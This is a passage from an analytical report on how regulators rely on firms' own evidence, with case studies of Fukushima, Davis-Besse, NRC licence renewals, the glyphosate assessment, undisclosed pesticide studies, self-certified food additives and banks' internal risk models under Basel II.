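Design certification has changed more slowly. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for certifying changes to existing models, which allowed Boeing to treat the MAX as another 737.

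### Fukushima and the height of a wave

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. For decades, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had been estimating the largest tsunami likely to hit the plant.

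| Year | Basis for the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The wave that reached a nearby port after the 1960 Chile earthquake | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | A large earthquake off Fukushima, which government seismologists considered possible | 15.7 m |
| 2008 | A repeat of the tsunami of the year 869 | about 9 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 14 to 15 m |

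The civil engineering society's 2002 method for estimating tsunami heights started with the largest earthquakes on record for each stretch of sea floor. Engineers then varied the position and angle of the fault and planned for the highest wave that resulted. Reliable records went back only about 400 years and contained no very large tsunami earthquake directly off Fukushima, so the method gave a low figure there even when applied carefully. Power companies had paid for the research and employed many members of the society's committee. The parliamentary commission that investigated the accident found that the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had accepted the method without examining whether it was valid.

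In July 2002, five months after the society published its method, the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off north-east Japan, including off Fukushima. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the effect. According to evidence from later lawsuits, TEPCO's staff objected and NISA dropped the request.

TEPCO finally calculated the potential tsunami height in 2008, during a safety review that NISA had ordered for all reactors, and got 15.7 metres. That July, TEPCO executive Sakae Muto decided against starting work on defences and asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

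NISA did not have that figure, but it had plenty of other warnings. In 2006, a study group that included NISA staff and the power companies learned that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. In 2009, a geologist on one of NISA's own panels asked why TEPCO had left out the tsunami of 869. TEPCO then told NISA that such a wave might reach about 9 metres, well above the plant's seawater pumps. NISA set no deadline for new defences, and TEPCO's final report for the safety review, originally due in 2009, was delayed by years.

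NISA had several reasons not to press the matter. It was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its officials moved on to other jobs every few years, so they seldom knew as much as the companies. A strict new standard would also have implied that existing reactors were unsafe, which could have helped the residents who were suing to close them.

### Two accounts of the same failure

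The parliamentary commission, which reported in 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It had the power to demand documents, and it found that the power companies had lobbied regulators to keep new rules from disrupting existing plants or helping people who sued over them. This finding is much closer to the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for than anything in the inquiries into BP's spill plan. The commission argued that the companies had in effect come to control their regulator, largely because they knew more.

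The 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, put more emphasis on a belief that Japanese reactors were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. According to the IAEA, the operators held this belief and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. The IAEA also criticized the division of responsibility among several Japanese agencies and noted that TEPCO had taken no interim precautions after the 2008 calculation.

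The reports suggest different remedies. Outside reviewers might have corrected a shared belief, but if officials were colluding with the industry, they might have ignored the reviewers. The IAEA was unlikely to accuse a member state of collusion, because it answers to governments, many of which run nuclear programmes. But its explanation, unlike the commission's, accounts for why TEPCO neglected a risk that nearly ruined it. A company that merely wanted to manipulate its regulator would still have wanted to protect its own reactors.

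The reports also differ over how much the tsunami mattered. The commission thought the earthquake might have damaged safety equipment at one reactor before the water arrived, while the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had affected the main safety systems. If the IAEA is right, the tsunami estimate was even more important.

It is uncertain whether an order from NISA would have prevented the accident. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented. The ruling concerned a sea wall, but TEPCO could also have put watertight doors on its electrical rooms or moved some generators uphill, which would have been cheaper and quicker.

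At the Tokai plant, about 110 kilometres to the south, the operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after the local prefecture published a tsunami estimate in 2007 that was higher than the plant's. The work was almost complete when a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived. One pump flooded through an unsealed opening, but the others kept two of the three emergency generators running, and the reactor cooled safely. This is only one plant, and it faced a much smaller wave than Fukushima did, but an outside estimate does seem to have led to the wall that protected it.

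### Davis-Besse and a seven-week delay

Neither the FAA nor NISA had much independent knowledge of the hazard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had more knowledge and resources, including its own risk analysts and inspectors who worked full-time at the plants (a model some people now propose for AI companies). It still allowed a dangerously corroded reactor in Ohio to keep running.

In early 2001, staff at a US nuclear plant found serious cracks in the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor. If a nozzle broke off, the reactor would lose cooling water quickly. That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant. After FirstEnergy argued that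 the risk of waiting was small, the NRC accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002.

The argument used a probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the chances of each step in an accident. In simplified form:

added risk = yearly chance that a nozzle breaks × chance that the emergency cooling then fails × length of the delay in years

A delay of about seven weeks is roughly an eighth of a year, so even a worrying yearly risk looks small over that period. The yearly risk depended on how far the cracks might have grown, and FirstEnergy supported its estimate with earlier inspections that it had told the NRC were more thorough than they were. Crusts of boric acid, left by leaking coolant, had hidden part of the lid from the inspectors.

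The formula also left out the actual hazard, which was acid corrosion of the reactor lid. Both the NRC and the industry had believed that leaking coolant would dry out on the hot lid and do little damage. In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had carried about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the previous year, which is very high by industry standards.

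The plant had shown signs of corrosion for years. Filters in its radiation monitors clogged with rust so often that workers changed them every other day instead of monthly. A company report from 2000 included a photograph of rust-red deposits running down the reactor lid. NRC inspectors at the plant had access to that report but did not pursue it.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to wait. He also thought that NRC staff had in effect demanded proof of danger, when they should have required the company to show that the plant was safe. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the criticism and defended his staff's attention to safety. The GAO reported in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down and had instead used its guidance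 for licence changes. The GAO's consultants found that the NRC's risk estimate was poorly documented and too low.

The NRC ran its own calculation, but it relied on the company's account of past inspections and the industry's assumption about corrosion, so its estimate was less independent than it appeared. Reading the NRC's files more carefully would not have helped much, since its inspector general later found that its reviews of licence renewals contained text copied from companies' applications. In 2006, FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution over its false statements, and juries later convicted two former employees.

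### Withheld facts, untested assumptions and unused warnings

| Case | What the firm kept back | What nobody tested | Warning that the regulator had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The 10-second simulator result | That pilots respond within four seconds | Its own forecast of 15 crashes, after the first accident |
| Fukushima | The 15.7-metre estimate, until March 2011 | That the historical record contained the worst earthquakes | The 2006 finding that flooding could cut off all power |
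| Davis-Besse | How incomplete its inspections had been | That leaking coolant would not corrode the lid | Rust in the filters and the photograph from 2000 |

All three cases had all three problems, but in different proportions. Withheld information mattered most before the MAX entered service, because the FAA had almost no other way to find out how MCAS behaved. At Fukushima the untested method came first, and it gave TEPCO and NISA an official figure to cite against the larger estimates. At Davis-Besse the physical evidence was inside the plant, where the NRC already had staff.

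A legal duty to disclose would have helped most with the MAX and less at Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy was already breaking the law by giving the NRC false information. Independent analysts could have questioned the tsunami method or the four-second assumption, but they would have needed permission to doubt the official guidance as well as the company's calculations. Failures to act on warnings are harder to fix, because the regulators already had the information and decided to wait.

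In each case, the firm had offered a date by which it would deal with the problem. Boeing was rewriting its software, TEPCO had asked for more research, and FirstEnergy would inspect at its next shutdown. A short delay appears to add little risk in almost any calculation, because the yearly risk is multiplied by the length of the delay. The yearly risk is much harder to know, and estimates of it usually come from the firm that is asking for more time.

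The NRC's original deadline avoided that difficulty because it was the same for every plant in the highest risk group, regardless of the plant's own calculations. Nearly all of those plants met it. Davis-Besse's operator argued for an exception, and the plant turned out to have by far the worst damage.

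## Document comparisons of regulators' assessments and firms' submissions

Researchers can compare a regulator's report with the firm's application before anything goes wrong, whereas accident inquiries begin with a failure. They count what the regulator copied, what the firm left out and what the regulator worked out again for itself. Congressional staff used a similar method when they compared five oil companies' spill plans with one another, rather than with a regulator's report, and found them nearly identical. The method can cover a whole batch of approvals, but it measures only what officials wrote, and they may have checked more than that.

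### Licence renewals at US nuclear plants

A US nuclear reactor gets a 40-year licence, and its operator can apply for 20 more years. The operator has to show that it can manage the ageing of parts such as pipes and reactor vessels. By April 2007, the NRC had approved renewals for 48 of the country's 104 reactors. A company typically spent about $20 million preparing an application, and the NRC spent about $4 million reviewing it.

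The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's License Renewal Program* (2007) documented the copying mentioned in connection with Davis-Besse. The inspector general's staff examined how NRC reports from 13 sets of renewal reviews dealt with "operating experience", meaning what had happened to the equipment at the plant and elsewhere. They compared 458 passages with the companies' applications.

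| What the NRC's passage contained | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No account of how staff did the review, or no specific support for their conclusion | 159 | 34.7% |
| Text identical or nearly identical to the application | 191 | 41.7% |
| Other material that mostly restated or relied on what the company had supplied | 97 | 21.2% |
| Details of the staff's own review and independent support for the conclusion | 11 | 2.4% |

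The first two rows add up to the audit's headline figure of about 76 percent of passages with no substantive NRC comment. Opponents of renewal preferred to quote 97 percent, which adds the third row. Staff had more or less copied 42 percent of the passages.

The reports got fuller over time. In reviews of the three oldest applications, from 2000 to 2002, two-thirds of the passages were in the first row, compared with fewer than a quarter for applications from 2004 onwards. But only 10 of those 288 later passages were in the bottom row, so most of the added text still came from the company or relied on it.

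Some of the copying was misleading. In its report on the Millstone plant, the NRC wrote that its team had reviewed the operating experience of a corrosion programme, then copied the company's description of a downward trend in pipe replacements without quotation marks. A reader would naturally assume that the team had found the trend itself. In other reports, staff attributed the copied text to the applicant.

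NRC staff explained that a company may copy a passage from the agency's guide to ageing equipment, and the NRC may then copy it back from the application. That is a fair defence for standard descriptions, but a weak one for passages about a plant's own history. Managers also contributed to the copying by barring headquarters reviewers from taking company documents away from the plant, partly because the NRC might then have to release them to the public. Reviewers therefore had to write from notes and memory, and the application was the most convenient text available.

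The inspector general also tested whether reviewers could have done more. They generally did not search the databases in which plants log faults and repairs, and one said collecting a plant's experience took too much time or the databases were too hard to learn. The inspector general's staff, who had never used the databases, visited two sites and needed about five hours at each to learn the system and search the records of three plants. At each plant, they found matters that deserved follow-up questions.

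The operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina told the NRC in 1998 that it had seen and repaired minor, local failures of the protective coatings inside the plant's containment. The plant's database held 20 entries for degraded coatings between 1995 and 2003, and the coatings were still deteriorating in 2004. Only eight of the entries predated the licence renewal in May 2000, so the reviewers could not have seen the whole pattern, but eight were enough to prompt questions. NRC inspectors wrote that they had "verified" the coatings programme after reading documents about it and talking to a site engineer.

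### The NRC's reply

In October 2007, the NRC's managers accepted seven of the inspector general's eight recommendations. The eighth concerned when new standards should apply to existing plants. The managers promised standards for writing reports and more consistent reviews of operating experience, according to the memo that the Vermont Department of Public Service (2008) attached to a legal filing. Vermont had a reactor awaiting renewal and wanted NRC staff to search its fault database and mark any text they took from the application. The state's commissioner asked for an independent look, not a "parroting of the application".

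Several citizens' groups asked the NRC to suspend four license renewals until it had overhauled its reviews. The agency's lawyers opposed the request. In *NRC Staff Answer to Petition for Suspension of License Renewal Reviews*, Adler, Baty and Roth (2008) argued that the audit merely called for better documentation and gave no sign of a threat to public safety. They were right that the audit had not found an unsafe plant, but they understated its findings. Reviewers had told the inspector general that they generally did not check the companies' accounts against the plants' records.

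The lawyers also pointed out that nobody in a renewal hearing may challenge the adequacy of the staff's review. This makes the written report more important, because outsiders have little else from which to judge whether a review took place. The commissioners denied the petitions that October, with one dissenting in part (Vietti-Cook, 2008, *Staff Requirements*).

### Glyphosate in Germany

In the European Union, a member state drafts the safety assessment of a pesticide from a dossier that the manufacturers supply. Germany did this for the weedkiller glyphosate, using a dossier from a group of companies that included Monsanto, the maker of Roundup. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the health chapters. Members of the European Parliament from three political groups later commissioned a plagiarism expert and a biochemist at an environmental organization to compare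 the German report with the companies' application.

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019), in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, classified 50.1 percent of the content of certain chapters of the EU's glyphosate assessment as plagiarism. These chapters covered existing research on glyphosate's health effects, according to Quartz's *A plagiarism scandal rocking the EU centers on the safety*. EcoWatch's *EU Approval of Glyphosate Based on Review That Plagiarized Monsanto Studies* quotes the finding that the plagiarism occurred "exclusively" in the chapters on published studies. The title of *Study over half of the EU safety assessment for glyphosate is plagiarism*, a statement from GUE/NGL, one of the political groups behind the study, overstates the finding by applying the figure to the whole assessment.

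The most damaging passage that BfR copied was the companies' account of how they had evaluated the published literature, which BfR presented as its own approach. A copied description of method is false unless the agency really assessed the evidence that way, whereas a copied summary of a rat experiment may still be accurate.

BfR denied the allegation. According to Plagiarism Today's *Why Plagiarism Matters*, BfR replied that critics had misunderstood how such reports are produced. In BfR's view, an authority may adopt an applicant's wording once it has examined the text and agrees with it. BfR's *Independence and quality assurance of the European glyphosate assessment* (2019) adds that it considered studies solely on the basis of scientific quality and evidence. The members who had commissioned the comparison were not satisfied, and Noichl (2019) sent BfR their objections in *Open letter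 from Maria Noichl, Member of the European Parliament, to BfR*.

Reusing text can be reasonable, because rewriting a correct description of an experiment wastes a reviewer's time and may introduce mistakes. But when an agency reuses text, readers need to know which words are the company's and which judgments the agency made itself, and BfR could easily have used quotation marks.

### A ghostwritten review

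In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that found no health risk to humans from Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate herbicide. Emails that emerged in US lawsuits in 2017 suggested that Monsanto employees had written parts of the review without being credited. The journal retracted it in late 2025. Its editor cited the undisclosed authorship, possible payments to the authors and their reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies when other long-term cancer studies existed.

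It is hard to establish how much the review influenced regulators. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found in 2025 that it was in the top 0.1 percent of glyphosate papers by citations. The journal's editor wrote that it had significantly affected regulatory decisions, but the EPA said it had never based its conclusions on the review. Agencies sometimes cite papers that don't affect their decisions, so citation counts cannot settle the disagreement.

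Larry Kier, a consultant, discussed the 2000 review, which Monsanto had helped write, in the companies' application. The German report included a passage of his without naming him, so a reader could have mistaken a company consultant's opinion of the review for a government scientist's.

### What copied text proves

Copying proves that officials did little independent drafting. It is weaker evidence that they did little checking, and it does not show that they reached the wrong conclusion. In its report on the D.C. Cook plant, the NRC reproduced a long passage from the application but changed the name of another power station to "another nuclear power plant". Someone evidently read the sentence closely enough to edit it, but the edit does not show whether they checked the facts.

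A poor report can still reach the right conclusion, so counting the copied sentences in Germany's glyphosate assessment could not settle whether the assessment was correct. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly assessed the chemical for its next renewal. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) identified no critical area of concern in 2023, and the EU renewed the approval for ten years. This later assessment also relied heavily on company studies, so it does not fully vindicate the German one. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, and the scientific dispute continues.

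A low count of copied passages would not prove much either, because staff who know that outsiders are looking for copied text can paraphrase. The NRC's promised writing standards could have reduced the 42 percent to zero without any extra searches of a plant's database. A better measure would be how often reviewers consult a source that the applicant did not select, and how often this changes a finding.

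### Studies that European regulators did not receive

An agency can analyse every page of a company's dossier and still reach the wrong conclusion if the company has left something out. To find omissions, a researcher needs a separate list of the existing evidence, which another country's regulator may have.

*What you don't know can still hurt you* (Mie and Rudén, 2022) describes a 2001 study of glyphosate-trimesium, a form of glyphosate that companies no longer sell. The study was missing from the European dossiers. Researchers dosed pregnant and nursing rats, tested their young for developmental neurotoxicity, or harm to the developing brain, and found an effect on the offspring's movement. The European Chemicals Agency later confirmed the effect but said it could not tell whether the chemical or impurities had caused it.

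Mie and Rudén then checked whether this was an isolated case. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (2023), they identified 35 such studies that companies had given to the EPA and for which a European dossier was available. Nine of the studies, or 26 percent, were missing from the latest European dossier, and Mie and Rudén found no justification for any of the omissions. EU law did not generally require companies to run these studies, but it did require them to report any they had run.

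Three of the nine studies affected decisions once European authorities considered them. The study of abamectin, an insecticide, led EFSA to lower the doses it considers safe, which ruled out or limited some uses, such as on apples. The company had finished the study in 2005 and repeated part of it in 2007, but Austria had to ask for it more than a decade later. Mie and Rudén judged that four other studies could affect a safe dose or a hazard classification. One made no difference, and they had too little information to judge the last.

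"Undisclosed" covers different situations. European officials had evaluated the study of ethoprophos, another insecticide, in 2005 and reported no behavioural effects. It was missing from the 2016 renewal dossier, which a different company submitted. For some of the nine, the study's owner may have failed to tell the new applicant about it, and Mie and Rudén say they cannot know the companies' reasons. Their method also misses any study that a company withheld from both European and American regulators, so the true share could be higher than 26 percent, and the figure is not a reliable estimate for other kinds of test.

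Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of new studies before starting them, which makes it much harder to leave out a study with unfavourable results. The rule does not apply to older studies, which will make up most of the evidence for years because few approved substances are new. Of the 318 approved substances that Mie and Rudén counted, the EU had approved only four for the first time in the previous five years. Mie and Rudén suggest that officials who inspect testing laboratories should compare the labs' lists of past studies with the dossiers. This would also reveal studies that no regulator has seen.

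### Whether companies' evidence favours them

Even a complete dossier may be biased towards the company. For six of the nine missing studies, Mie and Rudén could compare the highest dose that the laboratory and a regulator each judged harmless to the offspring. The regulator's figure was lower in four cases and the same in two, and in one of those two the regulator identified a more serious effect at higher doses. Six cases are very few, but if these were honest disagreements, the laboratory's figure should sometimes have been the lower one.

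The design of a study can also be biased. Earlier tests of the fungicide fenamidone had shown effects on brain weight in one strain of rat, so the EPA asked Bayer for a neurotoxicity study in that strain. Bayer submitted one in a different strain, and the EPA asked it to repeat part of the work.

*Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (Mie, Rudén and Grandjean, 2018) questioned industry's neurotoxicity studies of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. The producer and the test laboratory disputed this in a *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"*, replying that regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and the EU had all reviewed and accepted the chlorpyrifos study. Those acceptances are much less reassuring if each agency read only the laboratory's summary than if it reanalysed the data.

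Medicine has far more evidence on this point. In the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled research that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. The estimate for results on harms was too imprecise to show whether the two groups differed.

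Part of this gap may be innocent, since companies may pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, and may test different drugs from those that universities choose. They can also tilt the results by comparing their product with a weak rival or a poor dose, or by publishing selectively. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks of trial quality did not explain the difference. Company-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment. So a regulator could find a company's trial technically sound even if the comparison makes the drug look better than it is.

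The studies behind these ratios are mostly published, whereas a drug regulator may hold unpublished trials and, in some countries, reanalyse the raw data. The ratios also concern whether treatments work, so they are not a sound basis for correcting a pesticide maker's toxicity figures or an oil company's spill estimate.

### Food additives that companies declare safe themselves

Some substances in American food have no government assessment to compare with the company's. New food additives need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a 1958 law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe. A company can decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies and does not have to tell the FDA.

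In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (2013), Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined who made the safety assessments in 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the assessment in 22.4 percent of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13.3 percent, and an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant in 64.3 percent. None came from a standing panel selected by a third party.

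This shows that every case involved a conflict of interest, but not that any of the additives was harmful. The FDA could at least question the companies that sent notices. Companies that sent none may have had weaker evidence, or may have just wanted to save time or keep a recipe secret. Comparing the two groups would require a list of the companies that sent no notice.

In March 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, directed the FDA to explore a rule that would stop companies from deciding that food ingredients are safe without notifying the agency. That September, the government's regulatory agenda included a proposal to make the notices mandatory. Such a rule would give the FDA a list of the ingredients and the companies' reasons for considering them safe. Manufacturers would still choose the experts who judge their products unless the rule changed that too.

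## Natural experiments on banks that calculate their own capital requirements

A regulator can check a bank's risk estimates much sooner than an oil company's spill plan, which may go untested for decades. If a bank estimates that each borrower in a group has a 1 percent chance of defaulting within a year, its regulator can count the defaults a year later. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks use such estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold. German banks switched to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years economists could compare estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement with estimates that did not.

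### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, as opposed to money borrowed from depositors and other lenders. A bank that lends €100, of which €8 is capital, can lose €8 and still repay its debts. Regulators set a minimum because banks would rather hold less capital and use the money elsewhere, and because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue spare them part of the cost of failure.

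The first Basel agreement, reached by an international committee of bank supervisors in 1988, set the minimum for an ordinary company loan at 8 percent, regardless of the borrower. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to a shakier company without holding any more capital. Basel II let banks choose between a similar flat rule and internal models. A bank with an internal model estimates each borrower's chance of default, and a formula turns the estimate into a requirement. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee gives this formula, shown here without its adjustment for the length of the loan:

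capital per euro lent = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]

- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year. The bank estimates it.
- LGD, or loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. Banks on the "advanced" version of the system estimate this too, while the others use a standard value.
- R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. The rules set it at almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD) for a large company.
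- N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and G is its inverse.
- 0.999 is the confidence level. Losses should exceed the bank's capital only once in 1,000 years.

For a loan with an LGD of 45 percent and a PD of 1 percent, R is 0.193 and the N term is 14 percent. The N term is the predicted share of such borrowers that would default in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. The formula subtracts the 1 percent expected to default in an average year, because banks should cover those losses from interest and provisions. Multiplying the remaining 13 percent by the LGD gives a capital requirement of about 5.9 percent of the loan.

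If the bank instead estimates the PD at 0.5 percent, the bad-year default rate falls to 9.8 percent and the capital requirement to about 4.2 percent. On a €10 million loan, the bank needs €417,000 of capital rather than €586,000, or 29 percent less. With the length adjustment for a standard 2.5-year loan, the reduction is about a quarter.

The same half-point cut in the estimated default probability of a riskier loan, from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, reduces the capital requirement by only about a tenth. A bank therefore gains most by lowering its estimates for borrowers that already look safe.

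The Basel Committee chose the 99.9 percent level partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates. But suppose a bank reported a 0.5 percent probability of default for all its borrowers when the true figure was 1 percent, and set its provisions to match. Under the committee's formula, its losses would exceed its capital and provisions about once in 250 years, rather than once in 1,000.

### Two banks, one borrower

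*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose internal models. These were mostly the largest banks, because the models were expensive to build and run. Supervisors examined each model before a bank could use it to calculate a portfolio's capital requirement, and the bank had to show it had already used the model internally for at least three years. There were too many models to examine at once, so the switch to internal models could take up to five years. In the meantime, the banks reported default estimates for both approved portfolios and those awaiting approval, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected their capital requirements.

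Many companies borrowed from more than one of these banks. Suppose Bank A's loan to a machinery maker is in an approved portfolio and Bank B's is not. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default in the next year, and a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of them. If banks in A's position consistently report lower figures than those in B's for the same companies in the same years, differences between the companies cannot be the reason. Each bank also had loans of both kinds, so the researchers could allow for some banks being more optimistic than others.

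Their data came from the register in which the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, records loans of at least €1.5 million. Nearly 300,000 annual loan records from 2008 to 2012 gave these averages:

| Year | Predicted defaults, estimate did not affect capital | Actual | Predicted defaults, estimate affected capital | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 2009 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
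| 2010 | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 2011 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 2012 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Banks predicted slightly too many defaults when their estimates had no effect on their capital requirements, but too few when the estimates counted toward those requirements. They underpredicted in every year of both the recession and the recovery. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower if they affected the bank's requirement. Correcting an error of that size in the median estimate would raise the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

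Supervisors held back the weaker models, and Behn and colleagues found that the approved ones were better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. Better models should have been less biased, which makes it less likely that banks got approval first for models that happened to be optimistic.

The errors were proportionally largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. In the quarter of approved loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default, and 0.53 percent did. Some of this gap would appear even if every bank were honest, because sorting loans by their estimates puts the accidental underestimates in the lowest group. The same sorting puts accidental overestimates in the highest group, which should make defaults there less common than predicted, but they were about 20 percent more common.

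### What the banks charged

The interest rates banks charged suggest that they did not believe their own low risk estimates. Rates averaged 8.8 percent on loans where the bank's estimate affected its capital requirement and 7.9 percent on other loans. For the same company in the same year, a bank whose estimate affected its capital requirement charged 1 to 2 percentage points more than a bank whose estimate did not. If it really thought the company was safer than the other bank did, it should have been willing to charge less.

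The finding on interest rates is the least certain of the German findings. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayments and company accounts. The same-company comparison uses only 1,677 records. A bank may also charge more because its loan is longer or because the customer has few alternatives.

Banks do not seem to have lowered their risk estimates for existing loans once a portfolio was approved. Supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. But in approved portfolios, banks underestimated default rates on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than on loans made in the year before it. Loans outside the approved portfolios showed no such difference.

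One possible explanation is that staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a company, such as doubts about its managers, which would lower the model's risk estimate without anyone altering the model. Another is that banks sought customers whose risk their models happened to underestimate, which requires no dishonesty. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They cannot rule out the second explanation, but the higher interest rates fit it poorly.

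### Why supervisors missed it

German supervisors tested the banks' models much more thoroughly than the Minerals Management Service tested BP's spill plan. Banks also had to validate approved models every year and adjust them if defaults did not match the estimates. The estimates were still too low, so even a substantive review of a firm's method may not be enough to make its results accurate.

The supervisors may have had trouble seeing the problem because they assessed one model at a time. Suppose a model covers 500 loans and predicts a default rate of 1.8 percent, or nine defaults a year. If the true rate is 2.6 percent, 13 borrowers will default in a typical year. Even if the model were accurate, 13 or more would default about one year in eight, so 13 defaults would not prove that the model is biased, whereas the same gap across more than 200,000 records is unmistakable.

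But the supervisors did not depend entirely on the banks. The Bundesbank already held the banks' risk estimates, the default records and the company accounts from which the researchers worked out interest rates. Its staff could have pooled these data, although collecting enough would have taken a few years. Behn and colleagues say their results are consistent with supervisors being either naive or captured.

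### Banks that are short of capital

If banks understate risk to reduce their capital requirements, those with the least capital to spare should do it most. In Germany, banks with less capital did report lower default estimates for the same company in the same year, and the bias was reversed in the best-capitalized quarter of the sample. Banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower estimates. But larger banks understated default risk less than smaller ones, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their requirements.

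Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Nine very large banks were sending US regulators quarterly default estimates in 2010, and six more had joined by 2013, so the researchers could compare each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates. Estimates from low-capital and high-capital banks could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

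A bank with little capital might simply be more optimistic about risk, so Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself as its capital changed. The relationship held, and it was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' risk estimates also explained less of the variation in loan interest rates, which suggests that these banks left information out of their estimates that they used when pricing loans. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reports the same main results.

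The American study is weaker than the German one in some respects. A bank that matches the syndicate's median looks unbiased even if every bank in the syndicate is too optimistic. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements.

The two studies also differ on which loans banks misreport most. In Germany it was loans to the safest borrowers, where a small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found more bias on loans to riskier borrowers and argued that a bank must cut those estimates more to save the same amount. Both arguments use the same curve relating estimated risk to required capital but lead to opposite predictions, so neither pattern alone is good evidence of motive. The link between misreporting and scarce capital is more convincing because it appears in both countries.

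Banks also understate risk in their trading, where the test is even quicker. For its shares, bonds and other traded assets, a bank reports the daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100, for example. If it loses more than this amount on eight of the year's 250 trading days, rather than the expected two or three, it has probably understated the risk.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They found that a bank's trading losses exceeded its own risk estimates substantially more often in the quarter after its equity fell. Turbulent markets could cause both the fall in equity and the larger losses, so they also used a point in the Basel rules at which the benefit of understating risk changes abruptly. This test supported their explanation that banks understated risk to lower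 their capital requirements. Underreporting was more frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most need accurate figures.

A bank can report a low risk figure by choosing one legitimate method over another. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected information on how banks simulate trading losses and how much past data they use. Reported risk varied systematically with these choices, and banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

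### The case for internal models

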